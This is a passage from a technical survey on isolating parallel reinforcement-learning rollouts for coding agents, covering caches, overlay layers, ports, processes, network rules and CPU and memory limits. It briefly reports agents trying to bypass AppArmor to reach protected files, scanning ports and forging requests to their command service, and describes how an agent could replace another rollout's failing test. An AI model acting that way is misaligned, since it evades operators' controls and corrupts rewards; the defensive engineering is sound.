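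Older versions of uv may not wait for other uv commands to finish before cleaning the cache. An earlier edition of the documentation, also at git.joshthomas.dev, warned that it was unsafe to run the cleaning command while other uv commands were running. An image with an old version of uv may therefore lack the protection that the current documentation describes.

An agent can also delete the cache directory with an ordinary file command, which ignores uv's locks in any version. Astral warns that changing the cache directly is never safe. If B is halfway through an install, it may look for a file that no longer exists and fail with an error unrelated to its task. The deletion also removes the lock file, which uv's own command leaves in place so that other processes can keep sharing the cache.

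If the package cache is deleted after an install finishes, packages installed as copies, clones or hard links keep their content. Every package installed through symbolic links breaks, which is why Astral discourages using symbolic links.

A rollout can damage a shared cache without deleting anything. If the trainer stops a rollout while uv is refreshing a cached download, that entry can become invalid. uv detects this and downloads the package again, but in offline mode the entry stays unavailable until someone refreshes it online. Operators often block network access during training, so one interrupted command could make a package unavailable to every rollout on the host that uses the cache.

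A build cache can also return the wrong result if an entry is poisoned, meaning its stored output no longer matches its inputs. An agent can cause this by editing a compiled file that is hard-linked to the cache, as in the date library example. The next build with the same inputs then receives the edited output.

A cache can also be poisoned without an edit to any output, if its key leaves out an input that affects the build. By default, uv rebuilds a local package only when one of three configuration files changes or a folder called src is added or removed. Astral calls this a heuristic that can lead to fewer reinstalls than desired.

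Parallel rollouts could make this worse. Two sandboxes, A and B, created from the same image hold the same project at the same path, with the same file times. Suppose they share a writable cache, and A changes the C code of a library that the project depends on, then builds it. The three configuration files are unchanged, so when B installs the project, uv could reuse A's cached build, and B would run A's code instead of its own. This applies only to packages that uv installs as dependencies, because it always rebuilds a local package that the user names directly in the command.

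The operator can reduce the risk in the project settings by adding the source files to the list that uv checks, or by telling uv to rebuild the package every time. Adding the Git commit to the list is not enough for coding agents, because they usually edit files without committing them.

Sharing a folder of packages can also lead rollouts to run different code under the same package name, depending on when they started. When uv installs from such a folder, it treats the files as unchanging and caches each one by name. If A rebuilds a package there under the same name, rollouts that have already cached the old version keep using it, while a rollout with an empty cache gets A's version.

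### Read-only layers with a private writable layer

The first remedy is to share the files without write access, most obviously by mounting a host directory into each sandbox as read-only. Huang and colleagues give two reasons why read-only mounts did not suit DeepSeek's sandboxes. The mounted directory hides any files the sandbox already had at that path, but both sets of files need to be visible together. Some tools also write to their own installation directory, as Python does when it saves compiled files, and a strict read-only mount blocks those writes.

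An overlay filesystem solves both problems. It stacks several directories and presents them as one tree. The lower layers are read-only, and one upper layer is writable. When a program opens a file, the kernel searches the layers from the top down and uses the first version it finds. If the program changes a file from a lower layer, the kernel copies the file to the upper layer and changes the copy. If the program deletes such a file, the kernel hides it by putting a marker in the upper layer. Each sandbox has its own upper layer, so these changes don't reach other sandboxes.

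In DSec, a container's lowest layer is the base image, which holds the operating system and common software. The next layer is the workspace, with the code repository and its dependencies, followed by any toolkits, such as the agent program. DeepSeek stores these layers in EROFS, a filesystem designed for read-only data, and publishes each update as a new layer instead of changing a published one. The file data stays on the cluster's shared storage, and each sandbox reads only what it needs. The writable layer is on the node's local disk.

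If the date library were in one of these lower layers, A's edit would go to A's writable layer. B would still read the original file, and deleting A's sandbox would delete the edit. Each microVM on DSec has the same arrangement inside it, with read-only disks for the base image and toolkits and a separate disk for writes.

Keeping files separate with shared read-only layers can also save time. Huang and colleagues compared these layers with unpacking a compressed archive of the workspace and toolkits in every sandbox, which also gives each rollout its own files. They replayed recorded commands instead of running a model, so the runs differed only in how each sandbox got its files. The full set of tasks took 79 minutes with archives and 45 minutes with shared layers. The archives also caused about 5.5 times as much disk writing. An operator who mounts a writable directory to avoid copying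 can therefore avoid it with a read-only layer instead.

Du and colleagues' LEGO-RL framework creates a fresh sandbox for every rollout but mounts the agent program and the grading tools read-only instead of installing them each time. In 50 paired tests, mounting the agent program reduced the median setup time from 7.82 to 0.51 seconds. With the grading tools mounted, the median verification took about a second longer, but the team kept this arrangement to make rewards reproducible. A read-only mount also prevents a rollout from changing the grading tools that other rollouts use.

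Read-only layers still depend on the software that delivers them. In production, Du and colleagues use one shared program to load image data instead of a separate one for each image. They accept weaker isolation between images to reduce resource use. A fault in the shared program could interrupt file reads in several sandboxes at once.

A layer also preserves any mistake made while building it. At DeepSeek, agents build many of the environments themselves and save the result for later rollouts. If a builder has the reference answer in its sandbox and accidentally saves it in the layer, every rollout that uses the layer receives the answer. DeepSeek gives builders and training agents separate accounts, and removes leftover data from the writable layer before saving it. Saving and restoring whole sandboxes raises further problems, which are covered under resets.

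### Private caches seeded from a clean copy

Layers work well for packages the operator knows about in advance, but agents also install packages during a rollout. Giving each rollout a private, empty cache is safe but slow, because eight rollouts of one task may each download and build the same packages.

The second remedy is to give each rollout a private cache that already contains the common packages. The operator installs those packages once in a sandbox where no agent has run, then publishes the resulting cache as a read-only layer. Each rollout gets its own writable layer on top, and the two layers appear as one ordinary cache directory. Packages in the read-only layer need no download, and anything new stays in the rollout's writable layer. uv may still hard-link files from the cache into the environment, but the kernel first copies them to the writable layer, so an edit stays inside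 the rollout.

Astral's advice for automated testing services, which also start from a clean machine each time, is that wheels built from source are usually worth caching because building them is slow. Downloaded wheels are often faster to fetch again than to save and restore, and a uv command removes them while keeping the built ones. Rollouts without network access need both kinds because they can't download missing packages.

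The operator also has to match uv versions, because uv divides its cache into separately versioned sections and ignores those whose format it does not support. Version 0.4.13, for example, changed the format for package metadata, so it does not use the metadata that version 0.4.12 stored. Both versions can safely share a cache directory, but a rollout may miss entries it needs if a different version filled the cache. With a network connection the install just takes longer, but offline it may fail.

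Where overlays are unavailable, the operator can copy the whole clean cache into each sandbox. That gives the same separation but takes more disk space, and a full disk can affect every rollout on the host. Du and colleagues avoid some local disk traffic by writing the temporary files from unpacking packages to the sandbox's own in-memory directory. A local package mirror can reduce repeated downloads, but agents that can upload to it can also use it to leave messages for one another.

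### One workspace for each rollout

The third remedy concerns the files the agent is supposed to change. Rollouts that run in separate containers or microVMs usually already have private working files. But many training systems run some tools in the training process, outside any sandbox, and those tools need another way to find the right files.

In Spreadsheet-RL, the software gives each rollout a unique identifier and its own directory, then copies the initial workbook there as data.xlsx. Every later tool call uses the workbook in that directory, and the grader reads the result from the same place. The agent can use the same file name in every rollout because the software chooses the directory.

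Several requests for the same workspace can arrive at once, before the initial copy is complete. Chi and colleagues use lock files and a manifest to keep these requests from interfering with one another. After submitting the workbook for grading, the software can delete the workspace automatically, so old workbooks do not accumulate over a long run.

If the identifier is missing or invalid, the tools reject the request instead of falling back to the shared dataset directory. A fallback would keep the rollout running, but it could let the agent edit the workbook that is copied for later rollouts. Every later attempt at that task might then start from a damaged file. A rejected request affects one rollout and produces an error that someone can find.

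Chi and colleagues chose directories over a separate server for each rollout because spreadsheet agents make many small requests, such as reading a few cells or deleting a row. Sending each request to a server would add delay, and the team would have to manage thousands of servers. They also rejected keeping the workbooks in shared program memory, because rollouts could overwrite one another's changes.

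The team acknowledges that a workspace directory keeps the workbooks apart but does not confine arbitrary code. Python programs written by agents run in a separate sandbox, which has to keep them out of other directories. Excel runs on another server, where a pool of long-running Excel processes handles workbooks from many rollouts. Separate directories do not protect those processes from one another. The team tested how well its agents learned to edit spreadsheets, but did not measure how much contamination the workspaces prevented.

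### When the filesystem fails

Rollouts with private directories can still share a filesystem, which an agent can damage. After DeepSeek restricted the files that agents could read and write, one agent tried to get around the restrictions to reach protected files. Its attempt corrupted the filesystem's metadata, the records that connect file names to their data, and forced the filesystem to shut down. Huang and colleagues present this as a side effect of a search for answers and do not report how many other rollouts it affected.

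The restrictions came from AppArmor, a Linux security mechanism that can limit a program's access to files even when it runs as root. AppArmor is stronger than ordinary file permissions, but it does not make the filesystem immune to damage. Any other sandbox with its writable layer on the same filesystem would probably have lost access to its files as well, even if no agent could read another's directory.

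A separate filesystem for each rollout reduces this risk. DSec's microVMs write to their own virtual disks, so corrupted metadata on one disk should affect only the microVM using it. Containers that keep their writable layers on one local filesystem share a failure domain. Operators who use them need to record which rollouts were on that filesystem, because if it shuts down, all of those rollouts' results are in doubt.

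## Keeping ports, processes and network access separate

Rollouts with private files can still affect each other through running programs. Web servers, databases and the service that carries out an agent's commands accept requests from other programs, which find them by port number, process number or name. If two rollouts use the same number or name, a request can reach the wrong program.

### Port collisions

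Suppose rollouts A and B share a network namespace, and both have to repair the login page of the same web application. A starts its copy on port 8080. B starts its own copy in the background, but it can't bind to the port because A's server is using it. B's server writes the error to a log file that B never opens, then exits. B's test then connects to port 8080 on localhost and reaches A's server. The test passes if A has repaired the login page and fails if it hasn't, regardless of what B wrote.

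Rollout B's agent can recover if it sees the error and chooses another port, but a grader that always tests port 8080 would still reach rollout A's server. This mistake is hard to find afterwards because both rollouts run the same application, so B's test log shows ordinary pages and no connection error.

Linux lets several servers listen on one port without an error if they all set the SO_REUSEPORT option and run as the same user. It then divides incoming connections among them. If rollouts A and B shared a port this way, some of B's requests would reach A's code, and the inconsistent results would look like an unreliable test.

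Giving each rollout its own network namespace prevents the collision, because B's test can then reach only B's server. This requires no changes to the agent or the tests.

*ProRL Agent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes another method for shared research clusters, which typically forbid Docker's background service. The NVIDIA framework gives each container on a machine its own local address beginning with 127, so one server can use port 8080 at 127.0.0.5 while another uses it at 127.0.0.6. If the containers share a network namespace, this works only for programs that use the assigned address. A server that listens on all addresses would still collide with others on the same port, and a test with 127.0.0.1 hard-coded would ignore the assignment.

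How much this separation matters depends on the tasks. In *SWE-MiniSandbox*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) replaced containers with a private mount namespace and a changed root directory for each rollout. They call their network isolation functional but less flexible than Docker's, and describe no separate network namespace. With 128 sandboxes in parallel on one machine, training raised a 7B model's score on a set of Python repair tasks from 7.0 to 11.8, compared with a rise from 7.8 to 12.4 with containers. When they graded the same patches in both kinds of sandbox, known limitations of their setup explained every difference between the grades.

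Light separation may therefore be enough for Python projects whose tests rarely start a server. But Yuan and colleagues did not set out to detect collisions, and their result provides little evidence about web applications, where nearly every rollout opens a port.

### Settings that bring collisions back

Operators sometimes choose host networking to simplify connections, but every rollout that uses it then competes for the host's ports.

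Publishing a port forwards a port on the host to one inside a container, so that a trainer elsewhere can reach the sandbox. Two containers can both use port 8080 internally, but they can't both publish it as port 8080 on the same host address. If the second container fails to start and the trainer doesn't detect the failure, requests meant for the second container go to the first. The operator can avoid this by having the container software assign each sandbox a free host port, or by connecting to each container's own address, as Amazon's Sandman does.

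Rollouts can also collide if they share a Kubernetes pod. Sandman uses Kubernetes to run containers across a cluster. Kubernetes groups containers into pods, and all containers in a pod share one network namespace. This suits a single rollout whose application and database run in separate containers, but two rollouts in the same pod would share localhost and compete for ports. Sandman creates a separate pod for each sandbox.

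Separate pods can still receive information about one another. A Kubernetes Service gives one or more pods a stable name and address, and by default Kubernetes lists all the Services in a namespace in the environment variables of each new container there. Yan and colleagues found 3,255 Services in their namespace, including 3,187 that another fleet had created for individual agents. They estimate that this added about 23,400 variables to each new container. In a production test, commands ran faster with the feature turned off.

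### Stopping another rollout's processes

An agent that gets the error "address already in use" may find the process on that port and kill it, which is reasonable if the agent started that process. But if rollouts share a process list and run as the same user, the agent can kill another rollout's server, and that rollout's next test fails because the server is no longer running. A command that kills every Python process is worse because it can end other agents' programs and test runs at once.

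A private process namespace keeps an agent from seeing or signaling processes outside it, so even a command to kill everything affects only the agent's own rollout. The operator can undo this protection by sharing the host's process namespace with containers, turning on process sharing within a pod, or running several rollouts inside one container.

Process namespaces also don't protect rollouts from an agent that can control the container software. Docker accepts commands through a control socket, a special file that operators sometimes mount into a sandbox so that an agent can build and run containers. Through the host's socket, the agent can list, stop and delete every container that Docker manages on that host. An agent that tries to free disk space by deleting all containers would delete other rollouts' sandboxes.

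Giving each rollout its own Docker service is safer. Huang and colleagues support this on DeepSeek's platform by running Docker inside a microVM and storing its data on that microVM's own disk. An agent that deletes every container there affects only its own work.

### Servers that outlive their episode

Agents often start a server in the background and leave it running. If the sandbox's processes are still running after the episode ends, the server keeps its port and memory, and the next rollout in that sandbox may connect to it.

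Stopping the agent's shell may not stop the programs it started. Linux puts related processes into process groups, and a cleanup program can kill a whole group. In an early version of Sandman, up to two child processes survived a timeout or reset, and the health check still accepted sandboxes that leftover processes had made unusable. Yan and colleagues then changed the cleanup to kill the process group, and the new cleanup removed everything in seven of eight test scenarios. In the eighth, a child process had started its own session and so left the group. Sandman finds such a process only when it compares the sandbox with its original state before reuse.

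Ending the whole process namespace is more reliable. When the first process in a namespace exits, the kernel kills all the others, including any that started their own sessions. Deleting the sandbox after each rollout does this cleanup automatically, as long as the deletion succeeds.

### Fixed names for databases, sockets and locks

Many programs find each other by fixed names. Private namespaces isolate some of these names, but not those in a shared folder or on a shared server. The table lists common cases.

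| Fixed name | What can go wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Test database on a shared server | B's test run deletes or rewrites the tables that A's tests are using | A database server in each sandbox, or a different database name for each rollout |
| Socket file in a shared temporary folder | B's program connects to A's service | A private temporary folder |
| Lock file in a shared folder | B waits for A to finish, or exits because it finds the lock | A private folder for locks |
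| File that records a server's process number | B reads A's number and stops an unrelated process of its own | A private folder for these files |
| Container name on a shared Docker service | B's container fails to start, or B deletes A's container of the same name | A Docker service for each rollout, or a different name for each container |

Databases need particular care because test software often deletes an old test database before creating a new one. Django, a Python web framework, gives the test database a predictable name and, when run with prompts turned off, deletes any existing database with that name. Two rollouts that run the same Django test suite against one database server can therefore delete each other's data during the tests.

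Isolating processes but not files can create a new error. Process 312 in A's namespace is unrelated to process 312 in B's, so if B reads the number A recorded in a shared folder and kills process 312, it stops one of its own programs.

Chi and colleagues give each rollout's workspace a unique identifier, which could also go into the names of the rollout's databases, sockets and containers. This would keep rollouts from using each other's resources by accident, but an agent that discovers the name of another rollout's resource could still use that resource. Zhang and colleagues send agents' commands through Unix domain sockets, which can have file paths instead of port numbers. That avoids port conflicts, but each rollout still needs its own path and permissions that keep other rollouts out.

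### Amazon's unprotected command service

A system that runs the model outside the sandbox needs a way to send commands in. Sandman uses a small server called execd to accept these commands. Execd can also read and write files, so anyone who can send it a request can control the sandbox.

Early deployments did not check who was sending requests to execd, so during a live check by Yan and colleagues, an unrelated pod on another machine could run commands in other sandboxes. Those sandboxes had their outgoing traffic blocked, but they could still accept incoming connections.

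An agent with the same access to another rollout's grading sandbox could replace a failing test, and the grader would report a pass. The trainer would receive a normal-looking result from the right sandbox.

Exposure differed between the four production campaigns that Yan and colleagues studied. In the two earliest, sandboxes had no outgoing or incoming rules, so Sandman's own rules would not have stopped one agent from sending commands to another's sandbox. In the later two, every sandbox had the outgoing block, which should have stopped agents from connecting to each other's sandboxes, but other pods on the cluster could still have connected to them.

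No one knows whether an agent ever used this access. Yan and colleagues observed no exploitation, but they did not audit for it, and execd kept no request logs. An agent would have had to find another sandbox's address and work out the request format, which is plausible because agents on DeepSeek's platform scanned ports and sent forged requests to their own sandbox's command service.

Sandman now requires a secret token with every request except health checks. Each sandbox has a different token, so an agent that finds its own sandbox's token can't use it to access another sandbox. If a cluster gives a deleted sandbox's address to a new one, the new sandbox also rejects any delayed command meant for the old one, because the command carries the old token.

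Network rules provide a second barrier. Before execd starts, two short-lived containers with permission to configure the network install the rules and exit. The container that runs execd and the agent's commands lacks that permission, so even a root user inside it can't change the rules. The incoming rules allow only the trainer's pods and the sandbox's own machine to reach execd. The outgoing rules allow replies and traffic within the sandbox and block everything else, including the cloud provider's metadata service, from which a program may be able to obtain the machine's credentials.

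Tests that created one sandbox at a time had a median creation time of 2.2 seconds without the two sets of network rules and 3.7 seconds with both. In a burst of 10,000 requests with both sets, Sandman delivered half the sandboxes in 154 seconds and all of them in 315 seconds. Three runs without the rules took 100–104 seconds to deliver half and 237–282 seconds to deliver all. The configuration with both sets ran only once, so the exact difference is uncertain, but an extra second or two adds little to rollouts that last several minutes.

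The protection has to cover every way of creating a sandbox. In one training comparison, the pool that supplied grading sandboxes used tokens, but when the pool returned certain errors, the trainer created sandboxes directly, without tokens. This happened for 2,361 gradings, or 4.3%.

In another live check, all six pods labelled as having no outgoing access reached the internet, because the software that created them had added the label without installing the rules that block access. Sandman now rejects the label unless it also installs the rules. Operators should test a block by trying to connect from inside a sandbox rather than rely on its label.

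### Choosing which connections to allow

Blocking all outgoing traffic is the simplest policy, but it can change rewards. Yan and colleagues graded the reference solutions to 500 coding tasks under different conditions, and 11 received a different verdict when they blocked outgoing traffic. Operators need to find such tasks before training and apply the same network rules to every rollout of a task. Otherwise two identical solutions can receive different rewards.

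DeepSeek instead allows selected connections. The training framework specifies which websites and package mirrors a task may use, and a small program in the kernel filters each sandbox's traffic by address, port and protocol. A task might have access to Python packages but not JavaScript packages, and the rules can change between its stages. Agents can't contact other sandboxes directly as long as those sandboxes' addresses are not on the permitted list. Rollouts can still affect each other if they can write to the same permitted service.

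Network filters also do not control socket files inside a sandbox. For those, DeepSeek uses AppArmor to block agents from accessing the sockets of its command service, along with protected files.

### Sandboxes that no one deletes

A sandbox can also affect other rollouts after its trainer has stopped using it. In a stress test, Sandman deleted 7,612 of 13,516 rollout pods during the job. The other 5,904 remained until Kubernetes removed them at teardown.

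Agents could still have been using up to 1,723 of these pods, which leaves at least 4,181 more live pods than places for agents. The main text of the Sandman paper says this excess occurred at the peak of the test, but its more detailed appendix places it near the end of the job and reports the peak as a separate, earlier observation.

Cancelled requests caused the problem. A worker asked Kubernetes for a pod, then timed out or was cancelled after Kubernetes had accepted the request. This also stopped the code that would have deleted the pod. Kubernetes still finished creating the pod, although no worker was waiting for it. Meanwhile, the worker retried and created another.

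An abandoned pod of this kind has never run an agent, so it has no files or servers to leak, but it holds CPU, memory and a network address that active rollouts need. If each of the 4,181 pods had Sandman's usual 8 GiB of memory, they would fill about 200 of the machines that hold 21 sandboxes each. Retries can make this worse, because a crowded cluster creates pods more slowly, so more requests time out.

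Sandman now handles cleanup separately from the worker's request. If a worker cancels, the part of Sandman that creates pods waits for the creation to finish and then deletes the pod. If a request to the pool times out, the pool either keeps the late pod for another rollout or deletes it.

A pod can also be left behind when Kubernetes stores it but returns an error, because the worker then proceeds as if no pod exists. Sandman therefore attaches a unique identifier to each creation request. After an error, it looks up the pod by name and deletes it only if the identifier matches.

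The identifier matters because a different worker may already have a pod with that name, which can itself cause the error. Yan and colleagues tested an alternative that deleted the named pod after any error without checking ownership. It deleted the other worker's pod in all 40 trials, which could end that worker's rollout. The version that checked ownership preserved the pod in all 40.

Deletions can fail too, or succeed without the confirmation arriving, so Sandman repeats each one until it receives confirmation. As a fallback, it records the trainer's pod as the owner of its sandboxes, and Kubernetes removes them once that pod is gone.

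The team tested cancellation and errors at 25 different points, using a simulated Kubernetes service. The final version left no pod without an owner in 1,000 trials, or in another 25 on a real cluster. The problem also occurs outside Amazon. In a separate test, OpenSandbox, an open-source sandbox manager, left sandboxes running after 191 of 215 cancelled requests. That test gave sandboxes a four-hour lifetime instead of the default ten minutes, so they would normally have disappeared sooner.

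*Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes a framework whose rollout gateway is idempotent, meaning that repeating a call has the same effect as making it once. A worker can therefore retry after a network failure without creating duplicate state. Commands inside a sandbox generally aren't idempotent, so Sandman sends each one only once.

Sandman still does not search periodically for sandboxes without an owner, so an unforeseen leak could persist until the job ends. It can also lose pending deletions if the process that manages them stops. DeepSeek gives every sandbox a time limit and reclaims the sandbox when it expires, even without a deletion request. This catches unforeseen leaks, but the idle limit must be longer than the longest wait for the model's next action, or it will end rollouts still in progress.

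## Limiting damage through the kernel, CPU, memory and disk

Even when rollouts have separate files, ports and processes, an agent can crash the kernel they share, or use so much memory, processor time or disk that other rollouts' commands fail or slow down. Namespaces don't prevent this. The operator has to limit what each sandbox can use, and decide in advance how many rollouts a failure can affect.

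### Kernel crashes

Two kinds of agent behaviour have crashed the kernel on DeepSeek's DSec platform. One was the search from the root directory described earlier. Linux presents some kernel data as files under /proc, so the search read those too. One of them, /proc/kpagecgroup, lists the control group each page of memory belongs to, and reading it triggered a kernel bug.

The other crash happened in a task about exploiting software vulnerabilities. The agent's attack commands should have gone to a separate target virtual machine, but according to Huang and colleagues, they ran inside the agent's container and crashed its kernel.

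DSec's containers run inside larger virtual machines, so a crash like these stops only the containers in one virtual machine, including the reusable ones that run short scripts. Only a crash of the physical machine's kernel would stop everything on that machine. Still, a single virtual machine can hold many rollouts, and the one DeepSeek used for its container experiments had 96 cores and 512 GB of memory. DeepSeek can also keep different users' sandboxes apart, which protects one user's rollouts from another's crash but reduces the number of sandboxes that fit on a node.

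Amazon's containers use the node's kernel directly, so a kernel crash on a machine with 21 full-size sandboxes would end all 21, along with any other jobs running there. Running few sandboxes per machine limits this damage even without stronger isolation.

Operators can block some routes to a crash. Linux normally lets only the root user read /proc/kpagecgroup, so an agent running as an ordinary user would probably not have triggered the first bug. Hiding the file from the container would also work. A system call filter would not, because reading a file uses ordinary system calls. But these measures address only known bugs. Huang and colleagues say their access controls are not a general defence against kernel bugs, so tasks that involve attacking a kernel belong in a microVM or on a separate host.

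### Limits that apply to the whole kernel

A rollout can also disable its neighbours without crashing anything, by using up a resource that the kernel has a fixed amount of. Limits on CPU and memory don't cover all of these resources. The table lists five that matter for agents, with the Linux or Kubernetes settings that control them.

| Resource | What happens when it runs out | Limit for the whole kernel | Limit for one sandbox |
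|---|---|---|---|
| Process numbers | No sandbox can start a new process or thread | kernel.pid_max | pids.max in the control group; podPidsLimit in Kubernetes |
| Open files | Programs fail to open files or network connections | fs.file-max | No control group setting; RLIMIT_NOFILE limits each process |
| File watches, which notify a program when a file changes | Development servers and test runners fail to start or miss changes | fs.inotify.max_user_watches, counted per user | No control group setting; a separate user namespace can have a lower limit |
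| Connection-tracking entries, which the kernel's firewall keeps for each connection | The kernel drops packets from new connections | net.netfilter.nf_conntrack_max | No control group setting; firewall rules can limit connections from one address |
| Page cache, the memory that holds recently used file data | Programs reread files from disk and slow down | Physical memory | memory.max counts cached files; memory.low protects some from removal |

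Containers on a shared host can run out of process IDs. Every process and thread in a container uses one of the host's IDs, even though it also has an ID in the container's own namespace. Some systems allow only 32,768 IDs, which would leave about 31 per container on a node with 1,048 containers, the daily peak that DeepSeek recorded. A single agent whose test suite keeps starting processes could then prevent every other sandbox from running a command, including the command that starts the grader. Many current Linux distributions raise the limit to about 4 million, but a limit on each sandbox is still useful because it confines the failure to the sandbox that caused it.

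File watches are easier to overlook because Linux counts them by user. If containers run as root without separate user namespaces, as Amazon's do, they all share one limit. Linux also limits how many programs can watch files, often to 128 per user. A node running several hundred web development tasks could reach that limit even if every agent behaved normally.

The resulting errors can be misleading. A program that can't add another file watch gets the message "no space left on device", even if the disk is nearly empty. An agent that believes the message might delete its caches or build files to free space, and the trainer would see only a poor attempt.

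Traffic from separate network namespaces often passes through the host's firewall, which records every connection in one connection tracking table. If one agent opens thousands of short connections while downloading packages, the table can fill up and other agents' downloads will time out. The operator can raise the table's maximum size, but each entry takes kernel memory.

The kernel can discard cached files and read them again, so the page cache isn't exhausted in the same way. A rollout that scans a large dataset can still push out files that other rollouts use often. The kernel counts a cached page against the control group that first loaded it. When many sandboxes read the same image layer, the first one's memory use may include data that all of them share, so two identical rollouts can have different amounts of memory left before they reach their limits.

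### Running out of memory

What happens when memory runs out depends on whether one sandbox has reached its own limit or the host has none left.

In the first case, the kernel tries to free memory inside the sandbox's control group, for example by dropping cached files. If that isn't enough, it kills a process in the group. Other sandboxes keep their memory, which is the purpose of the limit. But if the limit is too low, the kernel can kill a rollout that was working correctly.

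When a sandbox runs out of memory, the kernel may by default kill only one of its processes. The sandbox might then lose its database while its tests continue, and the tests would report connection errors instead of a memory problem. The memory.oom.group setting makes the kernel kill all the processes in the sandbox's control group together. That ends the rollout, but the trainer can recognise what happened.

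If the host itself runs out of memory, the kernel can kill a process in any sandbox. It generally picks the one using the most memory, which may not be the one whose growth caused the shortage. Suppose a host has 60 GB available for ten sandboxes, each with a limit of 8 GB and a single large process. Eight of them use 6 GB each, and rollout B uses 7 GB. Rollout A starts to compile a project and grows from 2 GB to 5 GB, which brings the total to 60 GB. No sandbox has reached its limit, but the host is full. The kernel would probably kill B's process, even though B's memory use hasn't changed.

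Kubernetes gives each process a score that changes the order in which the kernel kills processes when memory runs out. Processes in pods that reserve all the CPU and memory they are allowed to use are among the last killed. Kubernetes also tries to remove pods before the host runs out of memory, starting with those that use more than they requested. Neither measure helps much if memory use rises faster than Kubernetes checks it.

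Memory limits can change rewards even when no other rollout shares the host. Yan and colleagues graded the reference solutions to 2,401 coding tasks and found 22, all from one Python project, that ran out of memory at 8 GiB but passed at 16 GiB. At 8 GiB, an agent that submitted one of those solutions would have received no reward. The larger limit also has to apply every time. In a separate set of 7,514 readings from Amazon's sandboxes, 116 showed declared and actual memory limits that differed, with one at 8 GiB and the other at 16 GiB. If such a mismatch affected only some rollouts in a group, two identical patches could receive different rewards.

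### How much headroom changes results

The best measurements of how resource limits affect agents come from evaluation. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes tests with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. Each task comes with a recommended amount of CPU and memory. Anthropic first treated this amount as both the guaranteed minimum and the maximum, so a brief rise in memory use could kill a container. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of errors in their Kubernetes pods, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

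The team then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, with the same Claude model, agent program and tasks. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources, and to 0.5% with no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement.

The errors explain only part of that rise. With up to three times the recommended resources, success rates stayed within noise, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points, but success rose by almost 4 points. Agents could use approaches that had been impossible, such as installing large packages or running memory-intensive test suites. In one statistics task, some models began by installing a standard set of data science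 packages and ran out of memory before writing any code. Others wrote the calculations themselves with Python's standard library and stayed within the limit.

A smaller test on SWE-bench, a set of real software issues, varied only memory. Across 227 problems with ten attempts each, increasing memory to five times the baseline raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic expected a smaller effect because these tasks need fewer resources.

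These figures show that agents' success depends on the resources they can get, which is a necessary step in the argument that neighbours matter. They do not measure contamination, because Anthropic varied the limits and not the number of neighbouring sandboxes. The team also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because of delays in the model's API, but did not measure this formally.

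The results suggest that a strict limit during training both adds false zeros and rewards agents that use lighter methods. The operator may want to favour lighter methods, but only if the limit is the same for every rollout. On an overcommitted host without firm limits, the available memory depends on how much neighbouring rollouts use, so the same heavy method might succeed in one rollout and fail in the next.

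Anthropic recommends setting the guaranteed resource amount and the kill threshold separately, with enough room between them for short peaks in use. The gap should be small enough that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench, a threshold of three times the recommended amount met this condition.

This advice needs care on a crowded host. Suppose 64 sandboxes each have a guaranteed 8 GiB and a threshold of 24 GiB on a machine with 512 GiB for sandboxes. The guarantees just fit, but the thresholds add up to 1,536 GiB. If many rollouts peak together, the machine can run out of memory before any rollout reaches its threshold, and the kernel may kill a process in any sandbox. Extra headroom reduces false failures caused by a sandbox's own limit but can add ones caused by the host running out of memory, so the operator has to measure how often peaks coincide.

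### Competition for the CPU

When CPU time runs short, the kernel doesn't kill anything, but programs take longer. This affects the reward when something has a time limit.

Huang and colleagues used the chess program described earlier to test two ways of reducing the slowdown. Without either, each step took 45.2% longer when background work used half the node.

The background work first ran under SCHED_IDLE, a scheduling class in which a program yields the CPU whenever a more important one is ready to run. This improved the chess program's step time by at most 3.4%. The gain was small because each physical core on these machines runs two threads at once. Linux treats the two as separate CPUs, but they share most of the core's circuits, so background work on one thread could still slow down the chess program on the other.

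Core scheduling deals with this problem by letting two programs share a physical core only if they belong to the same group. With the chess program and the background work in different groups, the slowdown at 50% load fell to 17.3%, and at low load the chess program ran almost as fast as it did alone. DeepSeek considered the remaining slowdown tolerable and did not add controls for memory bandwidth.

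Slowdowns like these could change an agent's reward. Suppose the test suite for its patch takes 100 seconds on a quiet machine and has a limit of 120 seconds. If the suite slowed down as much as the chess program, it would take about 145 seconds without protection and at least 140 seconds with SCHED_IDLE alone, so the patch would fail. With core scheduling as well, the suite would finish in about 117 seconds and the same patch would pass.

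Only test suites that already run close to the time limit are at risk. With a 120-second limit, a slowdown of 45.2% would time out any suite that needs more than about 83 seconds alone, while a slowdown of 17.3% would time out only those that need more than about 102 seconds. A longer limit also puts fewer suites at risk. Amazon allows 1,800 seconds for tests, so even a 45.2% slowdown would affect only suites that take more than about 20 minutes alone. These figures are only an illustration, because a suite that waits for the disk or uses several cores may slow down by a different amount.

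Core scheduling leaves half of a core idle when no other program from the same group is ready. It protects one class of work from another, so it does little for a host where every sandbox belongs to the same training run. If all the sandboxes count as latency-sensitive, they can still share cores with each other. An operator who grades in separate sandboxes could put only those sandboxes in the protected class, because a delay in grading is the most likely to change the reward directly.

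Another option is to give each sandbox a CPU quota, which Linux usually enforces in periods of 100 milliseconds. A sandbox with a quota of two CPUs can use 200 milliseconds of CPU time in each period. If it runs eight threads at once, it uses this up after 25 milliseconds and then waits for the other 75. The rollout becomes slower even on an empty machine, but its speed varies less between quiet and busy hosts. Without a quota, a rollout might get eight cores at night and two during a burst.

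A CPU quota can cause memory problems because many build tools start one job for every CPU they detect. In a virtual machine with 192 hardware threads, like the one in DeepSeek's container tests, all 192 might still be visible to a sandbox limited to two CPUs. A build tool in that sandbox then starts 192 jobs, which share two CPUs' worth of time but may each need several hundred megabytes of memory. The operator can avoid this by restricting which CPUs are visible to the sandbox or by setting the number of build jobs.

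CPU settings can change verdicts on their own, though this seems to be rare. When Yan and colleagues graded the reference solutions to 500 coding tasks, the verdicts on four tasks depended on the CPU quota or on the cores available to the sandbox. As in Anthropic's study, the team changed settings without adding neighbours. None of the four tasks had been in Amazon's training campaigns.

Quotas and core scheduling do not divide a GPU between rollouts, which takes separate mechanisms.

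### Runaway output and full disks

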